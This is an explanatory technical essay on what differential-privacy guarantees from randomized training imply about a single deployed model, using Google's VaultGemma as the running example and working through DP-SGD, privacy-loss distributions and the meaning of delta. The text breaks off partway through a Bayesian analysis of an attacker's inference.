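# What a guarantee about randomized training says about the one model that is deployed

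## Training as a random draw, and what a guarantee about it covers

Machine learning models are produced by partly random procedures. A developer chooses data, code and settings, which together make up a *training recipe*. Each execution of the recipe is a *run* and yields one model. Another run would almost always yield a somewhat different model, so each model is a *draw* from the distribution of models the recipe could produce. Some mathematical results guarantee that, across this distribution, bad models are rare or the harm they can do is limited. The developer then puts one draw into use, and this is the *deployed model*. How much the guarantee implies about that one model is a question for privacy research, learning theory, and anyone who wants to argue from probabilities that an AI system is safe.

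In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma 1B, a language model with one billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page gives the training guarantee as "ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1e-10". Both numbers limit how far certain probabilities of the training procedure can differ. Google's *VaultGemma model card* instead describes the benefit in terms of the finished model, as a limit on how far "the model's outputs can reveal information about any single training example". Training was random, but everyone who downloads the weights gets the same fixed file.

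### Sources of randomness

A neural network usually starts from random initial weights. Training then works through the data in groups called batches, either by shuffling the data or by picking each batch at random. Some training methods also add random noise on purpose. Hardware adds more variation, because processors working in parallel add up numbers in whatever order the partial results arrive. That order affects rounding, and the tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps.

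A guarantee need not use all of this randomness. The privacy guarantee behind VaultGemma takes its probability only over the choice of batches and the added noise. It holds for any initial weights, as long as they were chosen without using the private data. It doesn't account for rounding, because the mathematics treats the noise as an exact real number. The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* recommends whole-number noise for whole-number statistics partly because floating-point implementations, which round the noise, have had unexpected vulnerabilities.

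Computers generate most of their random numbers from a starting value, the seed. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four language models, giving the finished models further training on data in which they had planted email addresses and phone numbers. They repeated the experiments with seeds 42, 43 and 44, which gives three draws per recipe. If a developer writes the seed into the recipe itself, the procedure becomes deterministic, apart from hardware effects, and there is no probability left to bound. An outsider who learns the seed of the privacy noise can also regenerate the noise and subtract it, so the noise protects privacy only if its seed stays secret.

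### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced *differential privacy* (DP) in 2006. It requires that a randomized algorithm's output distribution change little when one person's data changes. The definition compares *neighbouring datasets*, which differ in only one record. In *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) use two datasets of $n$ records with $n-1$ in common. Other versions compare a dataset with a copy in which one record is deleted or blanked out. The developer decides what counts as a record, such as a person, a document or a fixed stretch of text. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this choice the *unit of privacy* in its glossary.

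An algorithm $M$ satisfies pure DP with parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

With epsilon at 0 the two distributions are identical, and as epsilon grows they may drift apart.

Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, is about the simplest algorithm that qualifies. Each respondent flips a coin in secret. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. A person whose true answer is no will say "no" 75% of the time, and a person whose true answer is yes will say it 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so epsilon is $\ln 3$, about 1.1. This figure compares the probabilities of the same response from two people with different true answers, so it describes the procedure rather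 than any particular "no" on a survey sheet.

Training methods for neural networks generally meet a looser condition, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

The extra term, delta, leaves room for outputs that break the $e^{\varepsilon}$ ratio, provided the excess over all of them stays within delta.

Sarwate and colleagues give an equivalent version in terms of guessing. An adversary sees the output and has to say which of the two datasets produced it. Write $P_{FA}$ for the chance of a false alarm (claiming the record was there when it was not) and $P_{MD}$ for the chance of missing it when it was there. DP then amounts to

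$$P_{FA} + e^{\varepsilon}P_{MD} \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad e^{\varepsilon}P_{FA} + P_{MD} \ge 1-\delta.$$

At VaultGemma's epsilon of 2, a test that falsely detects a record in 1% of training runs without it can correctly detect the record in at most about 7.4% of runs with it. These percentages are frequencies over runs, whereas the test gives only one result for the published model, and that result is either right or wrong.

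### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network under this constraint is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each step has four parts.

1. *Sample a batch.* In the usual analysis every training example enters the batch independently with the same small probability, so the batch size varies from step to step. Google used a variant that pads short batches and trims long ones to a constant size.
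2. *Clip.* For each example $i$ in the batch, compute the gradient $g_i$, a vector recording how the model's error on that example changes with each weight. If the vector is longer than a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$. The formula, as *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) gives it, is $\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min(1, C/\lVert g_i\rVert_2)$.
3. *Add noise.* Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation $\sigma C$. The factor $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
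4. *Update.* Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights a small distance against the resulting vector.

DP-SGD clips gradients because noise can hide a contribution only if its maximum size is known. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that DP-SGD imposes this maximum on the gradients instead of deriving a tight bound for the training procedure.

Clipping without noise carries no DP guarantee, and Noor and colleagues measured how much planted data could still be recovered from models trained this way. With ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-3.2-1B, they could recover at least half of the planted values once each appeared 10 times in the data. With clipping alone, this took 50 appearances for LLaMA-3.2-1B and 20 for Gemma-2-2B. With DP-SGD at epsilon 5, they recovered nothing from any of the four models, even at 50 appearances. The DP guarantee does not imply this last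 result, because it protects one training example at a time. For fifty copies of a phone number, the generic bound multiplies epsilon by fifty, which leaves no useful protection. The result at 50 copies is a measurement of the models they trained under the attacks they tried.

A full training run repeats the step many thousands of times, and each step can leak a little. Privacy accounting adds up these leaks into one epsilon and delta, using the sampling probability, the noise multiplier and the number of steps. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, point out that this calculation requires no model training, so Google could work out the epsilon of 2.0 before the first step. The result is an *ex ante guarantee*, a bound that a developer can state before the run, with a probability taken over the randomness of training. The size of an *ex post bound*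 depends on what the run produced, so nobody can state it until the run is over.

### Why nobody can read differential privacy off the weights

Two different algorithms can output the same set of weights, $w$. The constant algorithm ignores its data and always outputs $w$. The signalling algorithm outputs $w$ if Alice's record is in the data and some other weights if it is not.

Suppose someone now publishes $w$. If it came from the constant algorithm, it reveals nothing about anybody, because that algorithm outputs $w$ with probability 1 whether or not Alice is in the data, so epsilon is 0. If it came from the signalling algorithm, everyone who knows the algorithm now knows that Alice was in the data. Without her the probability of $w$ was 0, so no finite epsilon satisfies the definition unless delta is 1, which gives no protection. Inspecting the two files cannot distinguish these cases,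 because the files are identical and the algorithms differ only in what they would have output on a different dataset.

This is why *Lowering the cost of anonymization* says that the definition applies to the mechanism "and not to its output". Sarwate and colleagues contrast this with older anonymization methods, which treated privacy as a property of the released table. The older approach has the advantage that an outsider can check the table. With DP, an outsider has to trust or audit an account of how the developer produced the output.

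The guarantee does still hold when the weights are later used or modified, because of *post-processing immunity*. This is the property that no computation on an output can weaken its guarantee, provided the computation does not go back to the original data. Compressing VaultGemma, querying it a billion times or fine-tuning it on unrelated data therefore leaves the bound for the original training data intact. The guarantee does not cover new data used in fine-tuning.

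The Alice example is artificial, but ordinary training has a milder form of the same feature. It turned up in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) contains a proof that, for standard batch training, some pairs of datasets with and without a given point can lead to the same model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a way to exploit this: replace the batches that contain the point with batches that do not and that give nearly the same update, and the result is a valid-looking training log for a dataset without it. Even a complete step-by-step record, then, need not settle whose data went in. (This falls well short of DP. Two datasets may both be able to produce $w$ while one of them is vastly likelier to, and DP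 limits exactly that ratio.)

The unlearning literature offers two approaches to this. The 2021 paper argues for verifying the algorithm, while *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues for replacing comparisons between training histories with statistical guarantees on what a model generates. The two proposals seem to suit different worries. Testers can check whether VaultGemma will print a certain phone number when prompted, since that is a fact about its weights. But whether publishing those weights revealed that a certain web page was in the training data also depends on the training recipe.

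### VaultGemma's published numbers

*VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report by Google's VaultGemma Team, describes the recipe. The team trained the model on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using the same data mixture as Gemma 2 27B, an earlier Google model trained without DP. They packed the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each sequence is one unit of privacy. Training took 100,000 steps, with an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614.

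Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so any given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch and would have entered about four batches over the whole run. The noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the most that one sequence could contribute. A full-size contribution is therefore about 1.6 standard deviations, too large for the noise of a single step to hide well. Random sampling supplies much of the remaining protection, because an outsider does not know which few of the 100,000 steps used the sequence. According to Sinha and McKenna, the reason for sampling at random is that it gives the best guarantee for the least noise. The model can still learn because half a million sequences that pull the same way far outweigh the noise.

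The guarantee applies to individual sequences, so how well it protects a fact depends on how many sequences contain that fact. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on it, whereas VaultGemma can generally supply a fact that appears in many sequences. Long documents fill several sequences. The sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and the guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate units. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, the generic bound on all seven together has an epsilon of 14, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), which uses the same 1,024-token unit for a much smaller model, explicitly warns that a document spanning several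 sequences has no protection as a whole.

Separately from the proof, the team tested the finished model, VaultGemma, for memorization. They took about one million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the sample. A full match counted as exact memorization, and a match within 10% edit distance counted as approximate memorization. The test found neither kind in VaultGemma. It found detectable rates in all the Gemma models trained without DP, with lower rates in the newer ones. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design, so newer engineering does not explain its result.

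VaultGemma was the largest open model pre-trained entirely with DP when it came out, and no larger one seems to have followed by December 2026. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library used to train it, mentions that Google has fine-tuned models of several billion parameters with DP, but VaultGemma is the only pre-trained one it names. Noor and colleagues were still using VaultGemma as their privately pre-trained model in November 2026. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues also used it in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), and found it less factually accurate than the ordinary Gemma models. Likely reasons for the lack of successors are that DP training needs very large batches and produces less useful models. Sinha and McKenna judged VaultGemma to be about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier.

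### Three things a probability may range over

The bound on VaultGemma's training and the result of its memorization test concern different kinds of probability, though both look like reassurance about one model. At least three kinds of probability can apply to a trained model.

A probability may range over *runs of training*. Epsilon and delta are based on the results that would come from training many times with the same recipe and dataset but fresh randomness. They compare these with the results from a neighbouring dataset. A probability may instead range over *inputs to a fixed model*. The memorization test is an example, since it holds the weights constant and varies only the text samples, along with any randomness in how the model picks its words. Or a probability may express *ignorance about the fixed model*. If an auditor gives a 2% probability that a released model has a hidden flaw,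 the 2% describes the auditor's evidence, because the model either has the flaw or lacks it.

A failure rate averaged over training runs can differ greatly from the failure rate of the one model that is deployed. Suppose one recipe produces a perfect model 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise a model that fails on every input, while a second recipe always produces a model that fails on one input in 1,000. Averaged over runs and inputs, both have a failure rate of 0.1%. A company that deploys a model from the second recipe and serves a million queries should expect about a thousand failures. With a model from the first recipe, it will get either no failures or a million, and the outcome was already settled when training ended.

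Someone who knows only the training recipe can reasonably take its failure rate as their degree of belief that the model it produced is a failure. Similarly, after a fair coin is tossed and covered, one half is still the sensible degree of belief in heads for anyone who has not looked. Once people can prompt the model and study its weights, they should update their belief about it based on what they find. The ex ante failure rate stays the same, because it never described that model in particular.

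This distinction can be stated precisely for privacy. The blog post *Privacy Loss as a Random Variable* defines the privacy loss of an outcome as, roughly, the logarithm of how much likelier that outcome was with a person's data than without it. The post then treats this loss as a random variable because it depends on the algorithm's random choices. Each training sequence therefore has a distribution of possible losses before the run and a single loss after it. Google has published a bound that constrains the distribution, but neither its technical report nor its announcement gives the actual loss for any training sequence in the model it released.

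## The privacy loss of one trained model and the meaning of delta

Differential privacy compares two distributions of outputs, and *privacy loss* makes the same comparison for a single output. Let $D$ be the dataset that a recipe $M$ actually used, $D'$ a neighbouring dataset that lacks one person's record, and $o$ the output of the run. The privacy loss of $o$ is

$$L(o)=\ln\frac{\Pr[M(D)=o]}{\Pr[M(D')=o]}.$$

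If the output can take any value in a continuous range, probability densities replace the probabilities. A loss of 0 means that the output was equally likely with and without the record. A loss of 1 means that it was $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely with the record as without it. A negative loss means that the output was more likely without the record, which is evidence that the person was absent. Revealing this can also do harm, as *Privacy Loss as a Random Variable* points out, because some people may need to hide that they did not take part. If the output was impossible without the record, the loss is infinite, and anyone who knows the recipe can be certain that the record was there.

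$L$ is a random variable before the run and a single number after it. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) stress in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* that the dataset in the numerator is also the one that generates the output. Every record has its own loss, since leaving out a different record gives a different $D'$. For *VaultGemma*, Google's accounting takes $D'$ to be the training data with one sequence zeroed out, so the released weights have about 12.7 billion privacy losses, one per sequence.

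Pure DP means that $L$ stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ in every draw. For example, in the coin-flip survey from the previous section, if a respondent's true answer is yes, $L$ is $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) in 75% of draws and $-\ln 3$ in the other 25%.

### Laplace noise

Ted, in *The privacy loss random variable*, a blog post, works through a count of blue-eyed people. Suppose that the count is 1,001 with Alice and 1,000 without her. A statistician adds Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak at zero and the density $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$, and publishes the result. The constants cancel in the ratio, which leaves

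$$L(o)=\varepsilon\,\bigl(|o-1000|-|o-1001|\bigr).$$

If the published number is 1,001 or more, it is one unit closer to 1,001 than to 1,000, so the loss is $\varepsilon$. If it is 1,000 or less, the loss is $-\varepsilon$. In between, the loss rises linearly from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, so no output has a loss above $\varepsilon$.

The noise is symmetric, so half of all draws land at 1,001 or above and have a loss of exactly $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, another sixth of the draws have a loss of $-\varepsilon$, and the remaining third fall in between. No draw has a loss greater than $\varepsilon$, so it is the worst case, but it is also the most common outcome. Kifer and colleagues show that with the whole-number version of this noise, every draw has a loss of either $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, in the same proportions as in the coin-flip survey. Two quite different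 algorithms can therefore have the same distribution of losses.

The average loss is lower than the maximum because negative losses offset positive ones. For Laplace noise, the average is $\varepsilon-1+e^{-\varepsilon}$, or 0.43 when epsilon is $\ln 3$. For any algorithm that satisfies pure DP with a small epsilon, *Privacy Loss as a Random Variable* gives an upper limit of $2\varepsilon^2$ on the average. When epsilon is 0.1, this limit is 0.02, a fifth of the maximum. The average matters when many analyses use the same person's data, because the losses of independent analyses add up and most will be below their maximum.

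### Gaussian noise

DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which behaves differently. Let $\Delta$ be the *sensitivity*, the most that one record can shift the true answer, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. For a record that causes the full shift, only the ratio $\mu=\Delta/\sigma$ matters. Rescale the output so that the noise has standard deviation 1, and call the result $x$. Without the record $x$ is normal around 0, and with the record it is normal around $\mu$. The ratio of the two bell curves gives

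$$L=\ln\frac{e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}}=\mu x-\frac{\mu^2}{2}.$$

The record is in fact present, so $x=\mu+z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. Substituting this gives

$$L=\frac{\mu^2}{2}+\mu z.$$

The loss is itself normally distributed, with mean $\mu^2/2$ and variance $\mu^2$. Sommer, Meiser and Mohammadi (2019) prove this as a lemma in *Privacy Loss Classes* and add that no output has an infinite loss.

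When $\mu=1$, one record can shift the answer by one standard deviation of the noise, and the loss has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The loss is negative when $z$ is below $-0.5$, which happens in 31% of draws. In those draws, the published number makes Alice's presence look less likely, even though her record is in the data.

The privacy loss has no upper bound, because $z$ can be arbitrarily large. Whatever epsilon a developer chooses, some draws produce a larger loss, so Gaussian noise cannot satisfy pure DP. Guarantees for DP-SGD therefore include a delta.

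The rounding problem from the previous section can be severe. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, recall a 2012 demonstration in which the last digits of a noisy number often revealed the number before the noise was added. An attacker could rebuild the entire dataset even though the software had recorded a negligible privacy loss. They propose a whole-number version of Gaussian noise, which computers can sample exactly and which gives almost the same guarantees as continuous Gaussian noise.

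### What delta measures

The probability that a draw's loss exceeds epsilon can be larger than delta. With $\mu=1$ and epsilon set to 3, a loss above 3 requires $z$ above 2.5, which has a probability of 0.0062. This is about four times the smallest delta that satisfies the definition, 0.0015.

The reason is in the definition. Delta has to cover the gap $\Pr[M(D)\in S]-e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]$ for every set $S$ of outputs. Each output in $S$ has probability $\Pr[M(D)=o]$ with the record and $e^{-L(o)}$ times that without it. It therefore adds

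$$\Pr[M(D)=o]\,\bigl(1-e^{\varepsilon-L(o)}\bigr)$$

to the gap. This is positive if the loss exceeds epsilon and negative if the loss is below it. The worst set consists of exactly the outputs with a loss above epsilon. Adding up their contributions gives the relation that Canonne and colleagues state and prove:

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;1-e^{\varepsilon-L})\bigr].$$

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped, and delta has to cover the worst pair of neighbours.

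So delta weights each unlucky draw by how far its loss exceeds epsilon. The weight is near zero when the loss is barely above epsilon, one half when the loss exceeds epsilon by 0.69, and one when the loss is infinite. In the example, the average unlucky draw has a loss of about 3.3, and the average weight is about a quarter. Delta can also be calculated from two tail probabilities. The loss exceeds 3 with probability 0.00621 when Alice is present, and the same outputs have a total probability of 0.00023 when she is absent, so delta is $0.00621-e^3\times 0.00023$, or about 0.0015.

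Ted finds a similar gap for the blue-eyes count. With a noise variance of 3 and epsilon at $\ln 3$, the loss exceeds epsilon in about 5.4% of draws, while the exact delta is about 0.011. A developer who reports the 5.4% as delta makes a true claim, but a weaker one than necessary. Reading a published delta as how often the loss exceeds epsilon makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

The mistake is common. *Privacy Loss as a Random Variable* explains $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP this way. Canonne (2021) uses this reading in the body of the post *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* and corrects it in a footnote. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) call it incorrect in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*.

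Each choice of epsilon has its own smallest delta. For Gaussian noise with $\mu=1$, the values are:

| Epsilon | Chance that the loss exceeds epsilon | Smallest delta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.62% | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.023% | 0.000047 |
| 5 | 0.00034% | 0.00000058 |

The algorithm satisfies all five pairs of epsilon and delta at once. A single pair leaves most of the distribution of the privacy loss undetermined, and Kifer and colleagues compare the habit of looking at only one to "trying to understand an elephant by studying a single hair on its tail". Sommer and colleagues prove that, for algorithms with finitely many possible losses, the full curve of epsilon against delta determines the distribution.

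### What one pair implies about one run

One pair does still limit how often the loss can be large. Suppose that the loss exceeds $\varepsilon+t$ for some positive $t$. The weight of that draw in delta is then more than $1-e^{-t}$. If such draws had probability $p$, they alone would contribute at least $p(1-e^{-t})$ to delta. It follows that

$$\Pr[L>\varepsilon+t]\le\frac{\delta}{1-e^{-t}}.$$

*Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proves the same bound differently. Its proof considers the set of all outputs with a loss of at least $\varepsilon+t$, where $p$ is the set's probability with the record. Each output in the set is at least $e^{\varepsilon+t}$ times as likely with the record as without it, so the set's probability without the record is at most $e^{-\varepsilon-t}p$. The definition of DP then requires $p\le e^{\varepsilon}e^{-\varepsilon-t}p+\delta$,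 and solving for $p$ gives the bound.

As $t$ shrinks to 0, the right-hand side grows without limit, so the bound is uninformative for losses just above epsilon. When delta is tiny, however, the bound is already useful at a small margin above epsilon. Kazan and colleagues prove a version that also covers large negative losses. For an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, their version implies that the loss stays between about −1.0001 and 1.0001 in at least 99% of draws.

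VaultGemma's published guarantee has an epsilon of 2.0 and a delta of $1.1\times10^{-10}$. Setting $t=\ln 2$, about 0.69, makes the denominator one half, so the probability that any one sequence has a loss above 2.69 is at most $2.2\times10^{-10}$. The training data has 12.7 billion sequences, so at most about 2.8 of them have a loss above 2.69, on average over runs. This bound holds even if the losses of different sequences depend on each other, because expected values always add.

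| Loss above | Chance for one sequence, at most | Expected number of sequences, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | $1.1\times10^{-8}$ | 140 |
| 2.1 | $1.2\times10^{-9}$ | 15 |
| 2.69 | $2.2\times10^{-10}$ | 2.8 |
| 5 | $1.2\times10^{-10}$ | 1.5 |
| every finite level | $1.1\times10^{-10}$ | 1.4 |

These are upper limits based only on VaultGemma's two published numbers and the size of the data. In the released model, the true count for each row is a fixed whole number, quite possibly 0.

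The last row covers infinite losses, where the output proves that a sequence was in the data. A reader who has only the published pair cannot rule out a recipe that does this for an average of 1.4 sequences per run. To rule it out, the reader has to know what kind of noise the recipe used.

### Sudden and gradual failure

Canonne shows how much delta can permit with an algorithm that picks a random fraction delta of the $n$ records in a database and publishes them in full. Nobody would call this private, but it satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP for every epsilon, including 0.

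Kifer and colleagues work out the privacy loss for an algorithm of this type, which publishes a random sample of $m$ of the $n$ records. If the sample leaves out Jessie, a person in their example, it would be equally likely if someone else's record replaced hers in the dataset, so the loss is 0. If the sample includes her record, it could not have come from that other dataset, so the loss is infinite. Her record is included with probability $m/n$. Delta counts infinite losses in full, so here it does equal the chance of an unlucky draw.

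A common rule of thumb is therefore to keep delta far below $1/n$, so that such an algorithm would publish much less than one record on average. VaultGemma does not meet this rule if every sequence counts as a record. With 12.7 billion sequences, $1/n$ is about $7.9\times10^{-11}$, and the published delta is about 1.4 times that.

Less blatant algorithms can fail just as suddenly. Sommer and colleagues discuss noise that is uniform over a fixed range. Suppose a statistician adds a whole number from −5 to 4, each equally likely, to the count of 1,001. The result is 1,005 in one draw out of ten, and a true count of 1,000 could not have produced it. In the other nine draws the loss is 0. If the statistician publishes four such counts with fresh noise each time, the chance that at least one proves Alice's presence rises to 34%. Canonne and colleagues point out that binomial noise has the same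 defect at the edges of its range, though values at the edges are very unlikely when the range is large.

With Gaussian noise, every output is possible under every dataset, so no output has an infinite loss, and the chance that the loss exceeds a given level falls quickly as the level rises. With $\mu=1$, the loss exceeds 3 in one draw out of 160 and exceeds 5 in about one out of 300,000. The record-publishing algorithm with a delta of 0.0015 satisfies the same guarantee at epsilon 3, but its loss is infinite, and therefore exceeds 5, in about one draw out of 650.

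Two stricter forms of DP capture this difference by limiting how heavy the tail of the loss may be. *Rényi DP* has an order $\alpha>1$ and a limit $\tau$, and it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{(\alpha-1)L}\bigr]\le e^{(\alpha-1)\tau}.$$

The exponential makes large losses weigh heavily in this average. A single output with an infinite loss and a positive probability makes it infinite, so the record-publishing algorithm fails the requirement for every $\tau$. For an algorithm that passes, Markov's inequality (a positive quantity rarely exceeds many times its average) gives

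$$\Pr[L>\ell]\le e^{-(\alpha-1)(\ell-\tau)}.$$

*Zero-concentrated DP*, which Bun and Steinke defined in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), requires such a limit at every order at once, with $\tau=\alpha\rho$ for a single number $\rho$. Choosing the best order for each $\ell$ above $\rho$ then gives

$$\Pr[L>\ell]\le e^{-(\ell-\rho)^2/4\rho}.$$

This bound falls as fast as the tail of a bell curve. Gaussian noise satisfies the requirement with $\rho=\mu^2/2$, so at $\mu=1$ the chance of a loss above 10 is at most $2.5\times10^{-20}$.

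These general bounds have some slack. They bound the probability that the loss exceeds 3 at 0.044, but the true probability is 0.0062. Canonne and colleagues improved the conversion to delta by using the exact relation instead of the tail probability. Their formula gives a delta of about 0.005 here, compared with 0.044 from the older method and 0.0015 from the exact calculation. The VaultGemma team avoided most of this slack by using software that tracks the distribution of the loss numerically.

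In DP-SGD, the losses of the individual steps add up. Sommer and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for this: over many independent repetitions with finite losses, the total loss approaches a normal distribution. A rough calculation along these lines indicates what a typical draw of VaultGemma looks like. Let $q$ be the chance that a given sequence enters a batch, $T$ the number of steps and $\sigma$ the noise multiplier. If the sequence's gradient always has the maximum length, the standard deviation of its total loss is about

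$$q\sqrt{T\,\bigl(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\bigr)}.$$

With $q$ at 1 in 24,500, 100,000 steps and a noise multiplier of 0.614, this comes to about 0.05, and the mean is close to 0. So in a typical draw, including any given sequence should make the weights at most a few percent more or less likely. The approximation describes ordinary draws and breaks down in the far tail, where epsilon and delta apply. It still suggests that an epsilon of 2 is far larger than the privacy loss for most sequences in most runs.

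### Separate failures and shared ones

Delta applies to one record at a time, so it does not determine how failures cluster. For example, two algorithms might each handle a million records with a delta of one in a million. One publishes each record independently with probability one in a million. The other publishes the whole database with the same probability.

For each person, the privacy loss under either algorithm is infinite with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. Both algorithms satisfy DP with an epsilon of 0 and the same delta, and both publish one record on average. With separate coins, a run exposes nobody about 37% of the time and more than ten people about once in 100 million runs. With the shared coin, one run in a million exposes everybody and the rest expose nobody.

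A person deciding whether to contribute data may not care which algorithm the developer uses, but the developer and a regulator should, because a single release could be a disaster for a million people at once.

The figure of 2.8 sequences for VaultGemma is ambiguous in the same way. It would fit a recipe in which nearly every draw has two or three sequences with a loss above 2.69, or one in which all 12.7 billion sequences exceed that level together with a probability of $2.2\times10^{-10}$. In either case, by Markov's inequality, the chance that 1,000 or more sequences exceed 2.69 is at most 0.28%. A tighter limit would need information about how the losses depend on each other.

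In DP-SGD, the privacy losses of different sequences depend on each other to some extent, because all sequences share the same noise. If two sequences push the weights in nearly the same direction, noise that fails to hide one will tend to expose the other too. Sequences that push in unrelated directions should have nearly unrelated losses. A failure that exposes everyone at once is therefore implausible with Gaussian noise, but the published epsilon and delta do not by themselves rule it out.

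### Probabilistic differential privacy

*Probabilistic DP* takes the common misreading of delta as its definition. It requires that, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the loss lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Sebastian Meiser's *Approximate and probabilistic differential privacy definitions* (2018) is the usual reference on how this differs from $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP. Allard's encyclopedia-style entry, *(ε,δ)-Differential Privacy*, directs readers to Meiser's paper for a thorough study of the standard definition, and Ted credits the paper for the subtleties about delta.

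Probabilistic DP implies ordinary $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP with the same epsilon and delta, since no draw can have a weight above 1. The converse is false, and the two deltas can be very different. In the coin-flip survey, the loss is always $\ln 3$ or $-\ln 3$, roughly 1.099 in size. If epsilon is slightly lower, at 1.09, every draw exceeds the limit in one direction or the other, so the probabilistic delta is 1. The ordinary delta is only 0.006, because each draw exceeds the limit by so little.

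The probabilistic version seems more natural for someone who wants to know about one deployed model. It describes how often a draw is unlucky, which is what people usually think delta means. But it is not immune to post-processing, because a computation on the output alone can break the guarantee, even if it only discards information.

Kifer and colleagues give an example with two independent randomized responses about whether Jessie has cancer. Suppose that she does, that each response is correct with probability 75%, and that the agency publishes both. The losses of the two responses add. The total is $2\ln 3$, about 2.2, if both are "yes" (probability 9/16), 0 if they differ (probability 6/16), and about −2.2 if both are "no" (probability 1/16). The loss therefore exceeds 1 with probability 9/16, or about 56%.

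Deleting the second response leaves a single "yes" that has a loss of 1.1 and appears 75% of the time. The chance of a loss above 1 therefore rises from 56% to 75%, even though the deletion reveals nothing new about Jessie. It rises because the deletion merges the very revealing pair "yes, yes" with the uninformative pair "yes, no", and the merged output has a moderate loss that is still just above 1. Under a rule that only counts how often the loss exceeds 1, privacy has become worse. The ordinary delta also takes into account how far the loss exceeds epsilon, and at an epsilon of 1 it falls from 0.39 to 0.07.

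*Summarizing table*, part of the thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, lists a further defect of probabilistic DP. Choosing at random between two algorithms that satisfy it can produce a procedure that violates it. Ordinary $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP, Rényi DP and zero-concentrated DP have neither this defect nor the failure under post-processing. Kazan and colleagues report that practitioners rarely use probabilistic DP because of its failure under post-processing. Kifer and colleagues propose a variant, *probabilistically-bounded DP*, meant to keep the easier interpretation of delta.

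Statements of the probabilistic type still appear where a single run is the natural object of study. *Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (Ingo, Druschel and Garg, 2026) analyses networks that pass messages through a series of servers, each of which shuffles the messages it receives. An observer tracks one incoming message and assigns each outgoing message a probability of being that message. The guarantee is that, in all but a fraction delta of runs, the probabilities for any two outgoing messages differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The target delta is about one in a million or less, and the paper's main results have been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

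Accounting for DP-SGD usually covers an imaginary release that includes the noisy result of every training step. Google released only VaultGemma's final weights, which are computed from those results and so count as post-processing. If the accounting had shown only that the loss for the full sequence of steps rarely exceeds 2, the same might not be true of the final weights, for the same reason as in Jessie's case. But the guarantee with $\varepsilon = 2.0$ and $\delta = 1.1\times10^{-10}$ still holds after post-processing. It implies that the probability of a loss above 2.69 is at most $2.2\times10^{-10}$, so this bound applies to the weights that people can download.

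## What can be inferred once the released model has been seen

An attacker who holds a released model has one particular output and wants to know what it implies about one particular person. Suppose the attacker knows the training recipe and every record in the data except Alice's, and is unsure whether hers was there too. Only two datasets are then possible, $D$ with her record and $D'$ without it. After the attacker sees the output $o$, Bayes' rule gives

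$$\frac{\Pr[D\mid o]}{\Pr[D'\mid o]}=\frac{\Pr[D]}{\Pr[D']}\cdot\frac{\Pr[M(D)=o]}{\Pr[M(D')=o]}=\frac{\Pr[D]}{\Pr[D']}\cdot e^{L(o)}.$$

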